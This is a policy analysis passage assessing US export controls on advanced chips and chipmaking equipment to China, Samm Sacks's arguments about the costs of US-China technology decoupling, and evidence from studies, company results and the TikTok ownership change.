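Sacks thinks a control needs a stated aim, but accounts of the October 2022 controls differ about theirs. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step". Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to fatally undermine China's ability to make chips. The aim BIS gave is military, while the other two could also be economic.

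In the ChinaTalk interview, Sacks did not apply her three conditions to the controls. This section applies them, and she might reach different conclusions.

Her first condition, that a technology be essential to military technology, is the hardest for the controls to meet. BIS's description of the chips shows only that the military uses them, and she had ruled out military use alone as a reason for restriction. The same chips also train commercial AI models, and chipmaking machines are even less directly connected to weapons. Supporters of tighter controls reply that advanced computing could shape future military balances, as the Asia Society notes in its summary of Triolo's essay. That is a reasonable concern, but in stating her condition, Sacks did not say how to treat a technology that might become essential later.

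Her second condition is that knowledge of the technology be scarce outside the United States and like-minded countries. Chinese engineers can already design AI chips, as Huawei's Ascend series shows. Making them in large numbers is harder, and ITIF expected in October 2025 that Huawei would be unable to meet Chinese demand within the next year. The most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, meet this condition best, but knowledge of them may be spreading too. The CSIS podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese prototype, though a prototype is far from a machine that a factory can run every day.

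The third condition requires a US lead and similar controls in every other country that makes the product. Nvidia's best chips are ahead of anything made in China, but its weaker ones may not be, since Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei's chips compared favourably with those Nvidia was then selling in China. Under this condition, a limit on AI chips would have to rise as Chinese chips improve, which is close to Triolo's proposal for thresholds that adapt to the industry.

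Whether chipmaking machines meet the condition depends on US allies. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still urging Washington to rally its partners in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which suggests that allied controls did not yet match US ones.

Sacks required a technology to meet all three conditions, so a strict reading of the first would leave both chips and machines unrestricted. If officials read it loosely, they could restrict the best chips and the most advanced machines, provided allies did the same. The loose reading better fits her 2019 suggestion that photolithography machines should "perhaps" face tighter restriction. It is also closer to the view of Rasser and Wolf (2022) in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the Biden administration had chosen the right scope, scale and timing, despite some flaws.

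### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make what it can no longer buy. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says Beijing has made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective in response to US controls and gives its heaviest support to chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. Their goal was to make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

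In the Noahpinion interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller replied that Beijing had sought self-reliance for years before the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* likewise says that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago. Sacks herself told GZERO Media in 2019 that Beijing had been planning since the early 2000s to rely less on foreign technology suppliers, which supports Miller's point.

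But she also said those plans had been "an abysmal failure for years". So Miller may be right about Beijing's intentions, but the controls may still have made those plans more likely to succeed. Before 2019 Huawei spent billions on US parts despite the government's plans. When it lost those suppliers, Chinese ones gained a large customer they had struggled to win. The controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy from domestic suppliers, as Beijing had long wanted.

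Recent events can support either side. In December 2025, days after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the White House AI adviser David Sacks (not Samm Sacks) said that China was rejecting it in favour of domestic chips. He was citing news reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If he was right, Beijing wants self-reliance even when US chips are on offer, as Miller's argument predicts. But Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls that Washington could cut off the supply again. Either way, China's rejection of the H200 would weaken the hope that selling it chips will keep it dependent on US chips.

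### The US lead in computing power

Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they deny Chinese companies computing power in the meantime. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group dated 2 December 2026, estimates what the delay might achieve by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent US computing power through large US cloud providers, and the US lead peaks at 7 times in 2027. In the other, the US government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead reaches 12 times that year. The size of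 the lead by 2030 depends heavily on how well China's own chip production goes.

| US lead in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows weakly | Chinese chip production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Miller is right and Beijing will push equally hard whatever Washington does, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. If strict enforcement instead turns weak Chinese production into strong production, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold, the same as under the transactional approach with weak production. On these estimates, faster self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but would not produce a loss, and the United States would have had a larger lead in 2027. But the estimates stop in 2030, and a stronger Chinese chip industry would keep growing after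 that.

The strict scenario also assumes better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six other organisations in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US AI computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between its two scenarios, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

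The value of a temporary lead again depends on the aim. Rhodium describes a dispute over AI that helps to build its own successors. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think such AI could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, in which case a few years' delay might be enough. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expect more ordinary progress, in which case the delay would achieve less and the lost sales would matter more.

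## What decoupling would cost, according to Sacks

Sacks worries about lost sales mainly because they would leave US chip companies with less money for research. In the 2018 article that Majalla also carried, she and Laskai wrote that any attempt to separate the two countries' technology sectors by force would be "counterproductive at best and devastating at worst". They argued that the two sectors depend on each other for research, supply chains, talent and investment. The damage depends on how far the separation goes, and Sacks later drew two distinctions that help define its extent.

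### Degrees of decoupling

In her late 2019 interview with GZERO Media, Sacks distinguished the applications people use from the internet infrastructure underneath them. She expected the applications to divide, so that a traveller in Southeast Asia might order a car through China's DiDi instead of Uber, but she expected the infrastructure to stay shared. Her example was the domain name system, which lets a user anywhere in the world type a web address and reach the right site. If countries used different versions of it, she said, the internet would be truly fragmented.

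Separate applications would still require companies to build products to several sets of standards. Engineers would also advance more slowly if they no longer worked on common, open-source foundations. Sacks said decoupling had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" as both governments hardened their language, though it had not been inevitable.

In June 2020 she told the Technology Policy Institute that the choice was now between partial and comprehensive decoupling. She thought the earlier "dysfunctional equilibrium", in which trade and investment continued despite occasional flare-ups, was over. She expected partial decoupling, mainly because she did not think companies could remove China from their supply chains. She had heard that China was the most stable manufacturing base during the pandemic, while India, Vietnam and Mexico were "kind of in chaos". She called that a near-term point, but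 doubted companies could fully unwind their supply chains even in the long run.

### How separate policies add up

Many of the policies that separate the two countries have other purposes. Luo, Sacks and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, listed such policies on both sides for DigiChina, a Stanford-based project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy. Two of the four authors worked for organisations with a business interest in the subject, a law firm and a technology trade group. These are some of their examples from August 2020:

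| Area | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | Draft law allowing retaliation against "discriminatory" export controls | Huawei's listing and the 2020 rule |
| Data | Online mapping services must store Chinese geospatial data in China | Senate bill to keep certain companies from sending user data to China |
| Investment | Foreigners may own at most half of some telecoms and cloud companies | Order for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up its US operations |
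| Websites and apps | Blocks on Facebook, YouTube and Google products | Executive orders against TikTok and WeChat |
| Self-reliance | $1.4 trillion programme for 5G, data centres, AI and other infrastructure | Bills to fund US chip factories |

Luo and colleagues found that US measures tended to target China specifically. Chinese measures tended to guard against threats from many sources, strengthen domestic industries or retaliate against new US policies. But a rule can shut out US companies without naming them, as China's blocks on foreign websites do. Beijing was also restricting foreign investment in many sectors when Washington still took a fairly hands-off approach to technology. US policy therefore sped up a separation that Beijing had already begun.

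Each side's measures also gave the other reasons to adopt more. After BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule in May 2020, the Chinese government put $2 billion into the country's leading chip manufacturer. Luo and colleagues thought policies in both countries sometimes seemed poorly suited to their stated goals and did considerable damage to research and industry.

### Whether lost sales weaken US technology

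Sacks's economic argument is that limiting leading chip companies' sales to China damages their ability to innovate, because they make substantial profits there and put a major portion back into research and development. In 2018 she and Laskai named Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel as examples, but gave no figures. In May 2019 she repeated the claims about profits and reinvestment to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, again without figures, and warned that decoupling would severely harm US innovation.

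The claim about sales is well supported. According to The China Project's June 2019 *U.S.-China supply chains and innovation*, some US suppliers got 20 or even 30 per cent of their revenue from Huawei alone. The evidence on research is thinner. One unnamed Huawei supplier told the author that it earned 20 per cent of its revenue in China and put essentially all of that into research. But a company that lost those sales could pay smaller dividends, borrow or find other buyers instead of cutting research.

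In the New York Fed staff report *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied US companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They compared these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers, from three years before each listing to three years after.

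The affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 per cent and their workforce 6.6 per cent. They did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than expected within 20 days of the announcement, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and roughly $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the stock market sample.

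These results confirm that export controls are expensive for US suppliers, but not that the suppliers do less research, because Crosignani and colleagues' main results do not include research spending. They found no significant fall in capital spending, and took this as a sign that the controls had not greatly changed the companies' long-term investment opportunities. That is only mildly reassuring about research, because capital spending pays for buildings and machines, while much of a research budget goes on salaries.

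Crosignani and colleagues also found that suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with such customers than the comparison companies did, and started at least 60 per cent fewer relationships with Chinese customers. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared further controls or resale by unlisted customers to listed ones. This finding is awkward for Sacks as well as for supporters of broad controls. She wants the government to use controls as scalpels, but suppliers may treat even a narrow listing as a warning about China in general.

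ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a hypothetical decoupling and projects that US chipmakers could invest less in research if they lost access to the Chinese market and the sales it brings. The experience of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suggests the opposite.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research and development, rose by 57 per cent to $9.2 billion. It forecast about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming none from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses, so it can pay for its research without Chinese customers.

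But Nvidia is not typical. Demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than made up for its lost Chinese sales, whereas the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied did not find replacement customers. Sacks's argument is more plausible for a phone-component maker that relied on Huawei for a fifth of its sales. Nvidia's results also do not show whether Laskai and Sacks are right that serving a market as large as China makes companies develop methods they can use elsewhere.

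A broader study, *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), which has the same title as the DigiChina report, also counts against her. It measured how closely the two countries' innovation systems depend on each other and found that decoupling leads Chinese companies to patent more but earn less, because they have to reinvent existing technology. It found no comparable effect on US companies. So there is good evidence that export controls cost US suppliers money, but much less evidence that they weaken US innovation.

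Public money could also replace some of the lost private research. In 2019 Sacks urged Congress to invest in research, infrastructure and education, and cited a proposal to double research funding in fields such as AI, 5G and quantum computing. Such spending would protect US technology at taxpayers' expense. Crosignani and colleagues suggest supporting domestic demand for the restricted products, which would help suppliers more directly.

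### Talent, visibility and safety

Sacks describes losses of talent as well as revenue. In June 2020 she cited a study by MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, which found that some of China's top AI researchers had been moving to the United States. She expected many to return if Americans treated them as possible spies, and China would then benefit from their work instead of the United States.

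Government policy gave her grounds for concern. Luo and colleagues reported that the government had barred Chinese students with links to organisations involved in military-civil fusion, and that investigations of researchers connected with China had risen sharply. But Sacks did not estimate how many researchers would leave. She also accepted the purpose of some of the scrutiny, since she and Laskai had called industrial espionage a major risk.

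She also argued that decoupling would leave Americans knowing less about Chinese technology. As Chinese companies and researchers lose opportunities in the United States, Americans lose the contact that lets them see how those companies and researchers approach new technologies. Sacks believes this harms US security, which people who justify decoupling on security grounds often overlook. In her 2019 testimony she quoted the researcher Justin Sherman, who wrote that working with someone on AI gives far better insight than reading a paper or downloading code. However, joint projects also give Chinese researchers insight into American work, so the United States benefits overall only where it has more to learn than to lose.

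In the 2019 interview, Sacks worried most about what decoupling would do to safety. She said that computers would soon be part of every aspect of life and that nobody had yet agreed on rules for using them safely and ethically. She thought it would be dangerous if the best researchers and companies in different countries could not talk to each other about this. Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy in the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a related point at the April 2026 conference whose transcript Kuo published. She said it was unclear whether the United States would be immune if AI in China had destabilising effects.

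This is a good reason to keep talking, but governments and researchers can discuss safety even if neither country sells the other advanced chips. The argument works better against visa bans and limits on joint research, though it would also apply to export controls if Beijing responded to them by breaking off talks. In June 2020 Sacks said the two governments already had no high-level channel.

### Competition in third countries

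Sacks argued in 2020 that US and Chinese companies would increasingly compete in places such as India and Europe, and less in each other's home markets. A US measure aimed at China could therefore do harm elsewhere if other governments copied it or reacted against it.

Her example was the Senate bill to keep Americans' data out of China and other named countries. She said that after a hearing on the idea, Indian officials called their counterparts in Washington to ask why India could not require companies to keep data in the country if the United States was now doing the same. The United States had lobbied for years against these Indian rules, known as data localisation. Sacks feared that other countries would follow, and that US companies would lose access to the large international datasets they needed for AI.

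The story comes from Sacks alone, and she did not name the officials. India wanted localisation before the bill existed, and the bill gave it a better argument. That still harms the United States, which can't easily oppose a policy abroad while adopting it at home. Sacks preferred a privacy law that applied to every company, which might not have created the same problem.

Other governments had to respond to pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Sacks told GZERO Media that Germany had decided to judge all suppliers of 5G equipment by the same technical criteria. Germany would also consider the political system of a supplier's home country, which left it room to exclude Huawei. Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Germany, and Sacks's interviewer, Ian Bremmer, said that Beijing had threatened German car exports.

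Crosignani and colleagues offer firmer evidence that companies in third countries can gain from US controls. When BIS listed a Chinese company, the company's existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries. Their example is ASML, a Dutch maker of photolithography machines, which sold more to China until the Dutch government also restricted ASML's exports. This supports Sacks's condition that other supplier countries must have similar controls.

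### Interdependence as a vulnerability

Many supporters of decoupling consider the links between the two countries dangerous in themselves. In *Huawei and the U.S.-China Supply Chain Wars*, Lim and Ferguson (2019) quote the analyst Ely Ratner's conjecture that the Trump administration saw overdependence on China as "a problem in and of itself". If that is right, Sacks's evidence of interdependence strengthens the case for reducing it.

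The revenue from China that pays for US research can also give Beijing leverage. The China Project reported in June 2019 that Chinese government bodies had called in about a dozen US and other foreign companies and warned them against cutting off technology supplies. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in China has to take such a warning seriously. China's more recent rare earth countermeasures show that it can also hurt manufacturers that buy from it.

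But dependence on Chinese minerals and sales of US chips to China are different problems. A company can find a second source of rare earths and still sell chips to Chinese customers, while a ban on chip sales does nothing to secure its supply of minerals. Chip sales may give Washington some leverage, as long as China can't replace the chips. The vulnerability argument is strongest for imports that the United States can't easily get elsewhere and for Chinese equipment in critical networks, from which Sacks already wanted to exclude Huawei.

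Lim and Ferguson describe a dilemma for supporters of decoupling. Washington also wanted China to open its economy and let markets play a larger role, but Beijing has less reason to rely on markets if other governments can cut off its supplies. However, Lim and Ferguson thought that separating some sectors might reduce tension between the two countries, a possible benefit that Sacks's account of the costs leaves out.

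Sacks acknowledges that China poses risks. She and Laskai wrote that companies such as Huawei had risen partly by stealing intellectual property, and that Washington was right to counter such theft. In her House testimony, she accepted that it may be impossible to separate civilian and military uses of AI. In 2020 she said that Beijing's long-term goal was to push foreign suppliers out of core technologies, but that it was far from able to do so.

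That last concession weakens her economic argument. If Beijing intends to replace US suppliers as soon as it can, keeping trade open only delays the loss of their profits in China. The delay could still be valuable, because the companies would have more years of revenue to invest. But the argument weakens as Chinese products improve.

Some in Congress want to go much further than Sacks. One bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would make separation in AI an explicit goal, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US China Decoupling in AI* (2025).

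In the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), Jon Bateman described a "restrictionist" camp that wants to cut ties dramatically, a "cooperationist" camp that sees them as largely beneficial, and a "centrist" camp between them, which he joined. He wanted Washington to put most of its effort into strengthening US technology at home and to use restrictions mainly to buy time. He warned that without a clear strategy, the United States could set off a runaway decoupling, in which each side cuts ties early because it expects the other to.

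Bateman was more specific than Sacks about what he would restrict. He thought controls on 5G equipment and semiconductors were already strong, and that drone swarms, the US power grid and technology sold to Xinjiang might need tighter ones. He considered certain controls on social media, smartphones and geolocation data counterproductive.

Bateman and Sacks both wanted targeted restrictions and more investment at home. Sacks would tighten export controls where the United States is clearly ahead, whereas Bateman would impose restrictions where China is close to gaining a unique and lasting advantage. They differ partly because Bateman was also writing about imports and investment. An export control can't take away a technology that China already leads in, but an import ban can keep Americans from depending on it.

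### TikTok and the forecast of partial decoupling

In June 2020 Sacks suggested that the US government's treatment of TikTok would show which kind of decoupling was under way. The US committee that reviews foreign investment was investigating TikTok, which was trying to separate its overseas business from Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, and to keep American users' data in the United States. If officials accepted this, companies could still operate in both countries by keeping the two businesses separate. If they expelled TikTok, Sacks thought the two countries would be closer to complete decoupling.

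Washington did neither. In January 2026 a group of American companies including Oracle and Silver Lake took control of TikTok's US business, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). In July the Justice Department concluded that the app no longer posed a national security threat, and on 11 August the White House lifted the ban on using it on government devices. In *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), on the news site Techdirt, Mike Masnick points out that ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the business and that users never had to switch apps. He argues that a plain reading of the law still bars TikTok from government devices.

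Sacks's forecast of partial decoupling was right by her own marker, because TikTok stayed, although the fence she described was not enough and ByteDance had to give up control. But that forecast was easy to get right. In his foreword to Bateman's report, Schmidt asked whether partial separation meant cutting 15 per cent of technology ties or 85 per cent, and Sacks's forecast would fit either.

TikTok is also a poor guide to other sectors. Nvidia expects no data centre computing revenue from China even though Washington now allows some H200 sales, so the two countries have almost completely decoupled in advanced AI chips. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that the two countries' innovation systems have become steadily more integrated since 2000.
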